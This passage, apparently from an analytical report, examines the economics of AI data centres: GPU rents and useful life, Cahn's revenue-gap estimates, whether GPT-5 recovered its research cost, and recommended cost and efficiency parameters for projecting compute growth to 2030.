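CITP had argued in December 2025 that rents had fallen to running costs plus a small margin. But at $2.10 an hour, an H100 earned about 15 times the cost of its electricity. The A100 is a better test because it is older. It rented for $1.35 an hour that month, which left about $7,500 a year on the same assumptions. Hardware that cost $31,000 per A100 in 2020 needs to earn $7,400 a year to cover its full capital cost. The chip was still earning enough after five years, which is hard to reconcile with a three-year life.

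Research Affiliates reports much lower H100 rents, below $1 an hour in early 2026, which would leave only $3,600 a year. But the contract price was $2.35 an hour in March, so the lower figure probably applies to a small or unusually cheap part of the market.

Claims about how far rents have fallen also depend on the starting point. CITP measures a 70% drop from a peak of more than $8, when H100s were scarce. Bloomberg News reports that the H100 still rents for almost 80% of its launch price.

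### Why high rents may not last

Newer chips rent for much more. On 28 November 2026, a B200 rented for $9.52 an hour and a B300 for $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Bernstein estimates that a GB200 accelerator costs its owner $1.77 an hour over a five-year life. Rent at five times the owner's cost is a sign of shortage, which also keeps the price of older chips up. If supply catches up, the glut CITP predicted could still happen.

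A shortage of power could also lead owners to retire old chips that still rent for high prices. At current prices, an H100 earns about $1.90 an hour per kilowatt of IT power. A B200 earns about $4.70, or $3.90 after paying for its own hardware. An owner with no spare power could therefore double its income by replacing H100s with B200s, if it could get them. The replaced H100s might still earn money somewhere with spare power, but their new owner would have to pay for another building.

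Current rents therefore support a life of five or six years, on the strength of a market in which buyers cannot get enough chips.

### Cahn's calculation

The best-known estimate of the revenue that AI needs comes from David Cahn of the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital. In September 2023, Cahn, in *AI’s $200B Question*, started from Nvidia's expected GPU sales of $50 billion a year and doubled the figure twice:

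$50 billion × 2 = $100 billion, to include the rest of the data centre and its energy

$100 billion × 2 = $200 billion, to give the businesses using the chips a 50% margin

He then subtracted what he considered generous guesses at AI revenue, including $10 billion a year each for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple. That left a gap of more than $125 billion for each year of spending.

Cahn has repeated the calculation three times, most recently in July 2026. The second column is worked backwards from his totals.

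| Date | Nvidia's yearly sales implied | Revenue required |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50bn | $200bn |
| June 2024 | $150bn | $600bn |
| June 2025 | $210bn | $840bn |
| July 2026 | $375bn | $1.5tn |

In *AI's $1.5T Question*, Cahn (2026) also reaches $1.5 trillion another way, by doubling the $750 billion that forecasters expected the largest cloud companies to spend on data centres in 2026. Adding up all four years gives roughly $3 trillion.

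These totals are revenue over the lifetime of the equipment, as Cahn states, but other writers often treat them as annual. Dubach, for example, describes the $600 billion as yearly revenue and compares it with the $50–100 billion that AI was earning. Spread over 5.5 years, $600 billion is $109 billion a year and $1.5 trillion is $273 billion.

### Testing the multipliers

The first doubling assumes that Nvidia's sales are half the cost of a data centre. In Bernstein's 2025 breakdown, GPUs alone were 39% of the cost, which implies a multiplier of 2.6. But Nvidia also sells networking and whole racks. If it supplied all the hardware, which was 68% of the cost, the multiplier would be 1.5. A multiplier of two is a reasonable middle value.

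Cahn's reason for this multiplier has changed. In 2023 he described the other half as mainly energy. In Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question* he added buildings and generators, and noted that Nvidia had used the same ratio in a presentation to investors. By 2026 he described the doubled figure as data centre capex. The later description is more accurate, because electricity over 5.5 years costs only about $3 billion per gigawatt, compared with $38 billion for construction.

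The 50% margin has also changed meaning. In 2023 it went entirely to the business using the chips, and Cahn warned that a profit for the cloud company would raise the total. In 2026 it covers both the cloud company and the AI product company.

The annual cost per gigawatt provides an independent check on Cahn's figure of $273 billion a year. At 22 cents per dollar of capex, $750 billion of capex costs about $168 billion a year, including running costs and a 9% return for the cloud company. If AI developers keep 30–40% of their revenue after paying for computing, they need sales of $240–280 billion a year to cover that cost, a range that includes Cahn's figure. If they keep 50%, they need $336 billion.

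Not all of the $750 billion is for AI. If three-quarters of it is, the required revenue falls to about $205 billion a year. But Cahn expects the version of the calculation based on Nvidia's sales to understate future requirements, because it leaves out Google's TPUs, other companies' chips and the rising cost of memory.

Covering all four years of spending, $3.1 trillion, over 5.5 years would take about $570 billion in revenue a year once every centre was in service. The research firm Exponential View put the industry's annualised revenue outside China at $175 billion in June 2026, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. But most of the centres paid for in 2026 were not yet running. Covering the first three years of spending would take about $300 billion a year, so revenue was nearly 60% of what was needed for the centres that could plausibly have been earning it.

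Other estimates are higher. Dubach cites the consultancy Bain, which calculated that the industry needs $2 trillion in revenue to break even on its spending, but that AI would generate $1.2 trillion even with very rapid adoption.

### Capex comes before revenue

The strongest objection to these comparisons is that builders pay for a data centre before it can earn anything. When capital spending is growing quickly, each year's revenue comes from the much smaller spending of earlier years.

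Suppose annual capital spending starts at $100 billion and grows by 70% a year, as the builders' spending has recently. Each dollar spent starts earning one year later, and then brings in 30 cents a year at an annual cost of 22 cents.

| Year | Capex | Revenue | Annual cost of centres in service | Revenue as a share of capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100bn | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| 2 | $170bn | $30bn | $22bn | 18% |
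| 3 | $289bn | $81bn | $59bn | 28% |
| 4 | $491bn | $168bn | $123bn | 34% |
| 5 | $835bn | $315bn | $231bn | 38% |

Every centre in this example makes a profit, but revenue never reaches 40% of the same year's capex. If capex stopped growing after year 5, revenue would rise to 68% of capex the following year, with no change in what any centre earns.

In year 5 of the example, the centres break even if revenue is 28% of capex ($231 billion ÷ $835 billion), so a lower ratio would be a real warning. That threshold covers only computing costs. If developers also need to keep 35% of their revenue for staff, marketing and other costs, it rises to 43%.

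Dubach estimates that AI revenue was about 15% of AI capex in 2025 and would be roughly 25% in 2026, and doubts that a business can last at that ratio. Those figures are low against a threshold of 43%, but far less alarming than against 100%. Revenue has grown faster than Dubach expected in February 2026, when he thought it might reach $80–120 billion for the year. June's annualised revenue of $175 billion is 39% of the $450 billion he assumed for AI capex, just below the threshold. Much of the increase came from Anthropic, whose annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May, according to Evans (2026).

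The lag helps the builders only if demand keeps growing. Dubach quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that if the company bought enough computing to support $1 trillion of revenue but took in $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy.

In 2024 Cahn rejected a related defence, that AI data centres are like railways, which were overbuilt and later filled with traffic. He argued that a railway owner has few competitors on its route, while companies renting out GPUs sell nearly the same product and tend to compete prices down towards running costs. Chips also lose value as better ones appear, so their owners cannot wait decades for demand. Rising GPU rents in 2026 count against his point about prices for now, but the chips' loss of value still limits how long revenue can lag behind spending.

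### Revenue compared with depreciation

Exponential View avoids the timing problem by comparing revenue with depreciation. AI sales outside China came to $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against an estimated $21 billion of depreciation on data centres and chips, according to Bloomberg News. Exponential View built its revenue figure from data on more than 1,000 companies and removed double-counted sales.

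That $4 billion surplus has to pay for power, staff and finance, and it also depends on a six-year life for IT equipment. If nearly all the depreciation is on such equipment, the surplus disappears at a life of about five years, the one that Amazon now uses:

6 years × $21 billion ÷ $25 billion = 5.04 years

Depreciation will also rise steeply. Wallstreetcn reports that Exponential View expects about $111 billion of AI depreciation in 2026 and about $2 trillion of cumulative AI-related capex by the end of that year. Writing off $2 trillion over six years would come to $333 billion a year. Some of the gap comes from centres that have not opened and buildings that last longer than servers, but the gap also suggests that the $111 billion covers only part of the $2 trillion.

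Revenue would have to keep growing while the price of AI falls. Exponential View found that the price of processing a million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, fell from about $17 in 2023 to about $2. Each 10% price cut raises use by 12–18%, which implies that revenue rises by only 1–6%. Developers also have to process the extra text, so they benefit only if their cost per token falls nearly as fast as the price.

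Each of these comparisons depends on what counts as AI revenue. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* lists figures for 2025 ranging from $37 billion, for US businesses' spending on generative AI, to $1.48 trillion, for everything the research company Gartner classes as AI spending. Only money that customers pay for AI services can repay the cost of the data centres, but Gartner's total includes much of the spending on the centres themselves.

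### Did GPT-5 pay for itself?

Developers use part of the computing they rent for research, which brings in no revenue until a later model goes on sale. OpenAI spent about $8.3 billion on computing for research in 2025 and $8.8 billion on running its models, according to the Epoch AI analysis *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argue that each model earns back its development cost, and that their companies lose money only because they are already paying for the next, larger one.

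Sevilla and colleagues tested that argument on GPT-5. OpenAI does not publish financial results for individual models, so they counted all its sales while GPT-5 was its main model, from 7 August to 11 December 2025.

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6bn |
| Computing to run the models | $4bn |
| Staff, excluding research | $1bn |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5bn |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2bn |
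| Research and development in the four months before launch | $5bn |

After the cost of running the models, gross profit was about $2 billion, or around 30% of revenue (90% confidence interval 25% to 45%). Subtracting other operating costs, but not research, gives an operating margin of about −5% (−30% to 10%). The estimate leaves out Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, which is about a fifth.

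The $2 billion of gross profit covered 40% of the $5 billion spent on research. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn back its development cost, but OpenAI replaced it after four. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably surpassed it within three.

The research period is somewhat arbitrary. Sevilla and colleagues count only spending after April 2025, when OpenAI released its previous reasoning model, o3. Earlier work also contributed to GPT-5, and some of the research they count will help later models. Including GPT-5.2 raises gross profit to about $4 billion by early March 2026 but also raises development costs to more than $7 billion.

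OpenAI's audited accounts, published after this estimate, don't change the conclusion. They show that OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research in 2025, not the $15 billion Sevilla and colleagues assumed, but that its cost of revenue was lower than they assumed. Using both audited figures gives GPT-5 a gross profit of about $2.6 billion and research costs of $6.7 billion, so it still recovers about 40% of those costs.

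This result counts against the claim that each model has already earned back its cost. A developer can still become profitable if its revenue grows faster than its research spending or if its models stay competitive for longer. Research costs the same however many customers a model has, so a developer with five times the sales could recover that cost in a fifth of the time.

### What a 100-megawatt centre earns in rent

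A data centre's owner can do much better financially than the developer that rents it. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that a 100-megawatt centre with Blackwell chips brings in nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. At that rate, a site that costs about $4 billion to build would bring in nearly $2.4 billion a year, so the owner could recover its investment in under two years.

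The estimate is consistent with rental prices. If the 100 megawatts are IT power, the centre holds about 49,000 GPUs, and $200 million a month is $5.60 per GPU per hour. At November's B200 rental price, the centre would earn about $270 million a month with 80% of its GPUs rented.

This income is also why builders order so far ahead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that opening a year late would cost the owner $543 million, while doubling electricity prices would cost $441 million over the centre's life. But they do not assume that income stays at its opening rate. In their 12-year model, the centre's life-cycle value is about $10 billion, little more than four years of revenue at that rate.

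The rent for a gigawatt would be $24 billion a year, nearly three times the $8.5 billion annual cost. OpenAI earned only about $10.5 billion per gigawatt from its own customers in 2025, so it could not have paid that rent out of sales. Long-term contracts are much cheaper, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft came to roughly $13 billion per gigawatt. High rents show that developers want more computing than they can get, but not that their customers will pay enough to support those rents.

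### When suppliers finance their customers

Critics also object that some AI revenue is the suppliers' own investment coming back to them, as when OpenAI spends Microsoft's money on Azure. Zitron's *am i meant to be impressed*, in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at more than 70%. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* deducts only about 30% for the same overlap. OpenAI's accounts suggest that 30% is too low, because Microsoft charged it $17.2 billion in 2025, which is 46% of the $37 billion of annualised AI revenue that Microsoft reported the following spring. If Zitron is right, Microsoft earned only about $11 billion a year from AI customers other than OpenAI.

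Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia record gains on their stakes in AI developers. These gains inflate their profits but not their revenue, and could reverse. Rosenthal points out in DSHR's Blog (2026) that if OpenAI had to sell shares at a lower valuation, its investors would have to report losses just as the AI business was weakening.

Outside lenders now carry some of the risk. Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley agreed to provide $63 billion to buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment for Anthropic, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. Broadcom can make these sales without using its own cash, but they still depend on the lenders' confidence that Anthropic can pay.

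The objection mostly weakens figures for cloud revenue and rents. Investors' money lets developers rent more computing than their sales would cover, which pushes up the rent for an H100 and makes a 100-megawatt centre look more profitable. The objection matters much less for the $13 billion that OpenAI's customers paid in 2025, since only about 2% of that came from Microsoft. Comparisons based on what final customers pay, such as Cahn's and Exponential View's, are therefore more reliable than those based on rent. If investors stopped covering developers' losses, rents would probably fall first, and older chips would reach the end of their useful lives sooner.

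## What cost assumptions should a model of compute growth use?

A model of compute growth should start from an all-in cost of about $42 billion per gigawatt of IT power in 2026, rising by about 3% a year, with computing power per watt growing by about 30% a year. If AI capex also grows by 25% a year, the world will have about 350 million H100-equivalents in service at the end of 2030, up from roughly 13 million at the end of 2025. The result depends more on how fast spending grows than on any of the cost figures.

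### From dollars to computing

One identity connects spending to computing:

computing added = AI capex ÷ all-in cost per watt × calculations per second per watt

AI capex here includes buildings and power equipment as well as computers. Dividing it by the all-in cost per watt gives how many watts it buys, and multiplying that by the calculations per second each watt supports gives the total computing capacity.

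The year 2025 provides a test. The five main builders spent $448 billion in the calendar year. In 2026 they account for about 80% of the world's data centre spending, and roughly 75% of their capex goes to AI. Applying both shares to 2025 gives worldwide AI capex of $420 billion. A gigawatt of IT power cost about $40 billion and supported 1.24 million H100-equivalents if it ran Nvidia's GB200:

$420 billion ÷ $40 billion = 10.5 gigawatts

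10.5 × 1.24 million = 13.0 million H100-equivalents

Josh You estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents sold. That implies that about 13.3 million were sold that year. The close match is partly luck, because both spending shares are rough estimates and Google gets its chips more cheaply than Nvidia's customers do.

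The easiest mistake is to count gains in chip efficiency twice. The price per calculation is the cost per watt divided by the calculations per second per watt. If each watt supports 30% more computing and still costs the same, the price per calculation falls by 23%. At that lower price, another $420 billion would buy 16.9 million H100-equivalents. The price already includes the efficiency gain, so a modeller who also multiplies by 1.3 gets 22 million, which is too high. If efficiency improves by 30% a year, computing per dollar rises 3.7-fold over five years, but counting the gain twice makes the rise almost 14-fold.

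A model can use either a falling price per calculation or a cost per watt with rising efficiency, but not both. The second option is more useful because it also shows how much electricity the computing needs. Cost per watt and computing per watt must both be measured against the same kind of power, either facility power or IT power. Combining cost per watt of facility power with computing per watt of IT power overstates the amount of computing by 20% at a PUE of 1.2.

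### What published models assume

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a price per calculation and has no term for watts. It assumes that one dollar buys 10¹⁸ calculations a year at the start of 2025, or $31,500 per H100. That price covers the chip alone, without a server or building. It is still very close to the actual all-in cost in 2025, about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, because buyers had moved on to chips that did more for the money, which offset the missing server and building costs.

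GATE's default rate of hardware improvement, 27.5% a year, is also close to the actual rate. The all-in cost per H100-equivalent fell from $55,000 in 2023 to $32,000 in 2025, so computing per dollar improved by 31% a year. But GATE starts with $200 billion of yearly investment, less than half the estimate for 2025. It also assumes that 30% of computing capacity wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Epoch AI took that rate from GPU failures in Titan, a US government supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Owners of Nvidia's A100 chips have kept them running for five or six years.

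Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), written for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, estimates how many chips manufacturers can make and then what those chips will cost. Dean expects chip production to grow 1.65-fold a year, limited by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and chip efficiency to grow 1.35-fold a year. Together, these would make the world's stock of computing power grow about 2.25-fold a year.

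The table compares his forecasts with estimates of what happened. The 2026 estimates use the values recommended below, and power means facility power.

| | Dean, 2025 | Estimate, 2025 | Dean, 2026 | Estimate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New computing, H100-equivalents | 11m | 13m | 25m | 29m |
| AI data centre spending | $400bn | $420bn | $600bn | $750bn |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $25,000 | $32,000 | $20,000 | $26,000 |
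| Power per H100-equivalent | 0.75 kW | 0.97 kW | 0.70 kW | 0.75 kW |
| Cost per watt | $33 | $33 | $29 | $35 |

Dean's 2025 cost per watt was right, but he underestimated the cost of an H100-equivalent because he expected chips to be more efficient than they were. His figures for later years imply that the cost per watt falls by about 8% a year from 2023 to 2027, but it has stayed flat or risen slightly.

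Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from OpenAI's forecast of its spending on computing to 2030 and assume that calculations per dollar keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate. They project that OpenAI's computing will grow at its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. In their model, the length of software task that AI agents can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of computing, so the slowdown delays agents that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033.

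The forecast depends much more on how fast computing grows than on its starting level. A starting price that is 20% too high would barely change the forecast dates, but the effect of an error in the yearly rate of improvement would grow every year. If the cost per watt rose by 15% a year while calculations per watt rose by 30%, calculations per dollar would improve by only 13% a year.

Their input is also a yearly bill for computing, so it should be divided by a different cost per gigawatt than capex. You reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. At the $13 billion per gigawatt that OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025, that would pay for an average of 3.8 gigawatts. Dividing by a construction cost of $42 billion per gigawatt would give 1.2 gigawatts, less than OpenAI already had. Outside forecasts of 5–6 gigawatts at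 the end of 2026 imply an average of about 3.7, which supports the first calculation.

Two longer-range Epoch AI studies can help check whether a projection is physically possible, but they don't use a price per watt and can't convert a budget into computing. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from 2024, considers whether power, chips, data and communication delays would allow training runs to keep growing. It finds that there would be enough chips for a run using 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents. Developers would need to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, but the study does not try to predict whether they will. *AI in 2030* gives a similar cost for the largest models and notes that AI developers' revenue would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 if it kept tripling each year.

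### Recommended values

| Parameter | Central value | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-in cost in 2026, per GW of IT power | $42bn | $37–49bn | Spread of published estimates |
| Yearly change in that cost | +3% | 0 to +15% | Flat hardware cost, rising facility cost |
| Hardware share of cost | 67% | 58–78% | Most estimates are close to two-thirds |
| Computing per GW of IT power in 2026 | 1.6m H100-equivalents | 1.3–2.0m | Mostly Blackwell, with TPUs and some Rubin |
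| Yearly gain in computing per watt | 30% | 20–40% | Chip and site records |
| Useful life of hardware | 5 years | 3–7 years | Rents and continued use of old chips |
| Average delay from spending to operation | 6 months | 3–12 months | Construction and installation times |
| AI share of builders' capex | 75% | 60–85% | Several rough estimates |
| On-site power plant, per GW of IT power | $0 with a grid connection, $2.5bn without | $0–3.1bn | Depends on the site |

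At a PUE of 1.2, $42 billion per gigawatt of IT power equals $35 billion per gigawatt of facility power. All amounts are in nominal dollars, so the spending forecast must be too.

Epoch AI keeps the cost per watt the same in every year. That is reasonable for hardware, but facility costs have risen by about 7% a year worldwide and rose by 13% in the United States in 2026. Hardware makes up 67% of the total cost. If hardware costs stay flat, those facility rates raise the total cost per watt by 2.3% and 4.3% a year, so 3% a year is a reasonable central assumption.

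A 15% yearly rise in the overall cost per watt is better treated as a stress test. Even if facility costs kept rising by 13% a year, hardware costs per watt would have to rise by 16% a year to reach 15% overall. Moving from the GB200 to Rubin raised hardware costs per watt by 9% on Bernstein's figures and 20% on BofA's, so a 16% rise is possible in one year, but four such years in a row would depart from the pattern since 2020.

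Independent estimates of the efficiency gain range from 24% to 43% a year. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per watt in leading AI supercomputers grew 34% a year, almost entirely because of better chips. Epoch AI's research overview, *AI data centers*, reports that the largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since mid-2024, and its power capacity every ten. Those rates equal yearly growth of 3.3 and 2.3 times, which implies an efficiency gain of about 43% a year. Dean's figures imply only 24%.

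Pilz and colleagues measured 16-bit performance, while Epoch AI's site records use 8-bit performance, so the two rates are not directly comparable. A Rubin site does no more 16-bit calculations per watt than a GB200 site, so a model of future 16-bit work should assume a much smaller gain than either rate would give.

By Dean's count, AI servers took 44% of capex at Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta in 2024, and he expected 57% in 2025. If servers and networking make up 67% of an AI data centre's cost, these figures give another estimate of AI's full share of capex, about 65% in 2024 and 85% in 2025. The 2025 figure is a forecast, but assuming a central value of 75% also reproduces the amount of computing sold that year.

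The useful life of chips determines when the model removes them. Replacing them costs less than building new sites because the building and its power supply last longer than the computers. At 2026 prices, replacing the computers in 10 gigawatts of existing data centres costs about $280 billion, compared with $420 billion for 10 gigawatts at new sites. The saving is smaller if the new racks need different cooling.

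### Construction time and the cost of delay

Builders pay for the facility long before it opens, but buy the chips near the end of the project. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a US data centre takes about 24 months from project approval to running its first chips. Their estimate is 22 months for the United Arab Emirates and two to three years for most of the other eight countries they studied. According to Epoch AI, the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years.

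Installing the computers is much quicker. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, unless satellite images show that cooling or power is missing. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and had cut this to weeks by the end of the year.

These times suggest an average delay of about half a year. If builders spend the facility money a year before opening, on average, and the hardware money four months before, the average dollar waits 6.6 months:

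0.33 × 12 + 0.67 × 4 = 6.6 months

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company needs about half a year to buy tens of thousands of GPUs, but one to two years to build a data centre for hundreds of thousands of them.

Installation delays matter because computing capacity is growing so fast. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in operation if chips took one quarter to install, and about 12 million if they took two.

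Delay also costs the owner money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculated how much various changes would reduce the $10 billion life-cycle value of the 100-megawatt US centre in their analysis.

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877m |
| Opening a year late | $543m |
| Electricity price doubles | $441m |
| Opening six months late | $353m |
| State tax incentives end | $338m |
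| Opening three months late | $178m |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172m |
| On-site turbines cost twice as much | $168m |
| Natural gas price doubles, with on-site power | $20m |

Opening a data centre a year late costs 23% more than paying double for electricity over the centre's whole life. The loss is still much smaller than a year's revenue, which would be around $2.4 billion at the rate the centre earns when it first opens, because the centre earns most of that income later and the owner can usually postpone buying the chips. If the chips have already arrived, they lose value in storage.

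Scaled up, the loss is $5.4 billion per gigawatt, or 13% of the construction cost. A builder might therefore pay for its own power plant. A gas plant costs $2.5 billion per gigawatt, about as much as a four-month delay, and the average wait for a grid connection in the main markets is more than four years. A model that includes the price of the plant but not the cost of delay would make on-site power look like a waste of money.

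### A projection to 2030

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate worldwide spending on data centres at almost $1 trillion in 2026. If 75% of that is for AI, the model should start from $750 billion.

The central projection assumes that AI capex then grows by 25% a year. That is close to the roughly 23% annual growth in the builders' operating cash flow and to the growth analysts forecast for the builders' capex in 2027. A forecast by S&P Global (2026) also supports this assumption. Its three categories of AI infrastructure revenue total $337 billion in 2025 and $1.16 trillion in 2030, which is growth of 28% a year.

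| Year | AI capex | Cost per GW of IT power | IT power bought | H100-equivalents bought | In service at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $750bn | $42.0bn | 17.9 GW | 29m | 34m |
| 2027 | $938bn | $43.3bn | 21.7 GW | 45m | 71m |
| 2028 | $1,172bn | $44.6bn | 26.3 GW | 71m | 128m |
| 2029 | $1,465bn | $45.9bn | 31.9 GW | 112m | 217m |
| 2030 | $1,831bn | $47.3bn | 38.7 GW | 177m | 352m |

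The last column leaves out chips bought in the second half of each year, which are not yet running, and removes chips after five years of service. The stock in service grows 2.6-fold in 2026 but only 1.6-fold in 2030. Growth slows even though spending rises at a steady rate, because the 2026 figure still reflects the much faster rise in spending from 2025.

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The projection's 2.1-fold growth in sales for 2026 may therefore be slightly too low.

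The next table changes only the yearly rise in the cost per gigawatt.

| Cost path | Cost per GW in 2030 | IT power bought, 2026–2030 | In service at end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | $42.0bn | 147 GW | 379m |
| +3% a year | $47.3bn | 136 GW | 352m |
| +15% a year | $73.5bn | 106 GW | 270m |

If costs rise 15% a year instead of staying flat, the computing in service at the end of 2030 is 29% lower. Purchases during 2030 are 43% lower, so the effect would keep growing after that year.

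Changing one parameter at a time shows which matter most. Each row uses the recommended range and keeps everything else at its central value.

| Parameter | Range tested | H100-equivalents in service at end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of AI capex | 10–50% a year | 260–569m |
| Computing per GW in 2026 | 1.3–2.0m | 287–438m |
| Efficiency gain | 20–40% a year | 290–425m |
| Delay | 12–3 months | 270–393m |
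| AI share of capex | 60–85% | 283–398m |
| Change in cost per GW | +15% to 0% a year | 270–379m |
| Cost per GW in 2026 | $49–37bn | 303–399m |
| Useful life | 3–7 years | 294–365m |
| On-site power plants | At every site to none | 333–352m |

Growth in AI capex has by far the largest effect on modelled compute growth. Among the technical inputs, chip efficiency matters more than the cost of a gigawatt. The useful life of chips matters much less for compute growth than for the annual cost of computing, because most chips running in 2030 will be less than three years old.

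A model of a single developer should also include that developer's share of the world's computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic together used an estimated 15–20% at the end of 2025 (You). If they quadruple their computing power each year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they cannot grow much faster than the world total. It is easy to overlook this limit when extending a developer's recent growth to 2030.

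### Fast growth raises prices

The projection uses the same cost per gigawatt whether spending grows by 10% or 50% a year. But when builders order faster than suppliers can expand, they bid up the price of memory, electrical equipment and skilled labour. Higher memory prices have already raised Amazon's 2026 budget by 10%.

GATE includes this effect through an adjustment cost. With its default settings, the price relative to a market without bottlenecks is:

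price multiple = ((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8x

Here x is the yearly rate at which buyers add computing, as a fraction of the existing stock. If buyers tripled the stock in a year while replacing 30% of it, x would be about 1.4, and computing would cost about 18 times as much as in a market without bottlenecks. Even with the mildest settings in GATE's recommended range, it would cost three times as much.

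The stock of computing power tripled in 2025, and computing got cheaper. GATE's starting price may explain part of the discrepancy, because it already included Nvidia's large profit margin and therefore some of the effect of scarcity. Even so, GATE's default settings are far too severe for recent conditions.

A simpler rule can link the change in cost to the growth of spending:

yearly change in cost = 3% + s × (growth of AI capex − 25%)

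In 2026, AI capex rose by about 79%, while the all-in cost per gigawatt rose from $40 billion to between $42 billion and $45 billion, the latter being Bernstein's estimate for Rubin. These figures suggest that s is between 0.04 and 0.18, so 0.1 is a reasonable starting value. Because this is only one year of evidence, modellers should also test values up to 0.5.

At 50% spending growth, if s is 0.1, the cost rises by 5.5% a year, which reduces computing in 2030 from 569 million to 533 million H100-equivalents. If s is about 0.5, the cost rises by 15% a year and computing in 2030 falls to 423 million H100-equivalents. Higher prices then cancel two-thirds of the extra computing that faster spending would otherwise have bought.

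Higher prices may not relieve some shortages within a few years. Dean expected growth in chip production to slow from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027, when AI chips would take up much of the most advanced manufacturing capacity at TSMC, which makes them. If that happens, extra spending will mostly raise prices, so the model should cap the number of chips directly.

### Revenue and borrowing limit spending

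The builders must also be able to afford the spending a model projects. The five main builders' capex had roughly caught up with their operating cash flow by late 2026. If their capex starts at $800 billion and grows by 25% a year while cash flow grows by 23%, they need about $120 billion of outside money in 2030. If capex instead grows by 50% a year, they need $2.2 trillion that year, three times their total debt in 2026.

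Epoch AI concluded in its study of Anthropic's data centres that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing. This is consistent with the central path, but it doesn't support extending 50% growth to 2030, because AI capex was already approaching 1% of the world's economic output in 2026, according to You's calculation.

Lenders will also want to see revenue. In the central projection, the data centres in service at the end of 2030 cost about $5.4 trillion to build. At 22 cents a year per dollar of construction cost, owning and running them costs $1.2 trillion a year. If AI developers keep 35% of their revenue for other costs and profit, customers need to pay about $1.8 trillion a year. Revenue outside China was running at $175 billion a year in June 2026, so it would have to grow by almost 70% a year to reach that by the end of 2030.

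If revenue grew by 50% a year instead, it could support about $3.2 trillion of data centres. Keeping AI capex at its 2026 level until 2030 would pay for slightly more than that, so spending would eventually have to fall. The calculation is too strict for companies such as Meta and Google, which also use AI computing to sell advertising, but it shows how much demand growth the central path already assumes.

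A model can include this limit by capping each year's planned capex at what builders can afford, given the previous year's revenue and available borrowing. Builders can exceed the limit for a year or two while investors expect growth, so the model should allow some delay before spending falls.

### Checking 2026 against shipments and new capacity

According to Eastmoney, Bernstein estimates that manufacturers will ship enough AI equipment to fill 35.5 gigawatts of data centres worldwide with their 2026 shipments and 43.3 gigawatts with their 2027 shipments, up from 27 gigawatts in 2025. Bernstein expects the US to add only 18 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2026 and 26 gigawatts in 2027.

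In the central projection, builders buy equipment for 17.9 gigawatts of IT power in 2026, or 21.4 gigawatts of facility power. Bernstein's shipment figure is 35.5 gigawatts, 66% higher than the facility figure. Installation delays cannot explain the gap, because buyers have to pay for equipment even before they install it. At Bernstein's own prices, the hardware for 35.5 gigawatts would cost about $900 billion. That is nearly all of the world's data centre spending for the year, and would leave almost nothing for buildings.

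Bernstein's figure of 27 gigawatts for 2025 has the same problem. Hardware for that much capacity would have cost about $660 billion, but the five main builders' entire capex was $448 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, which would draw a little over 10 gigawatts before other equipment. Scaling that up to the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and adding servers, networking and cooling, gives about 28 gigawatts for all years combined, only slightly more than Bernstein's figure for 2025 alone.

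Bernstein's estimate for Rubin also looks high, at 8.3 gigawatts of shipments in 2026, or about 29,500 racks costing $220 billion. Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July, according to Epoch AI, so nearly all of those shipments would have to come in the last five months of the year. For comparison, the four largest builders spent about $210 billion on everything in the third quarter.

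Bernstein may count equipment earlier, when chips go to server makers, or use each system's maximum rated power. Either method would raise its total without more data centres opening. Bernstein's shipment series is therefore a poor basis for a cost model unless the modeller can match its definitions.

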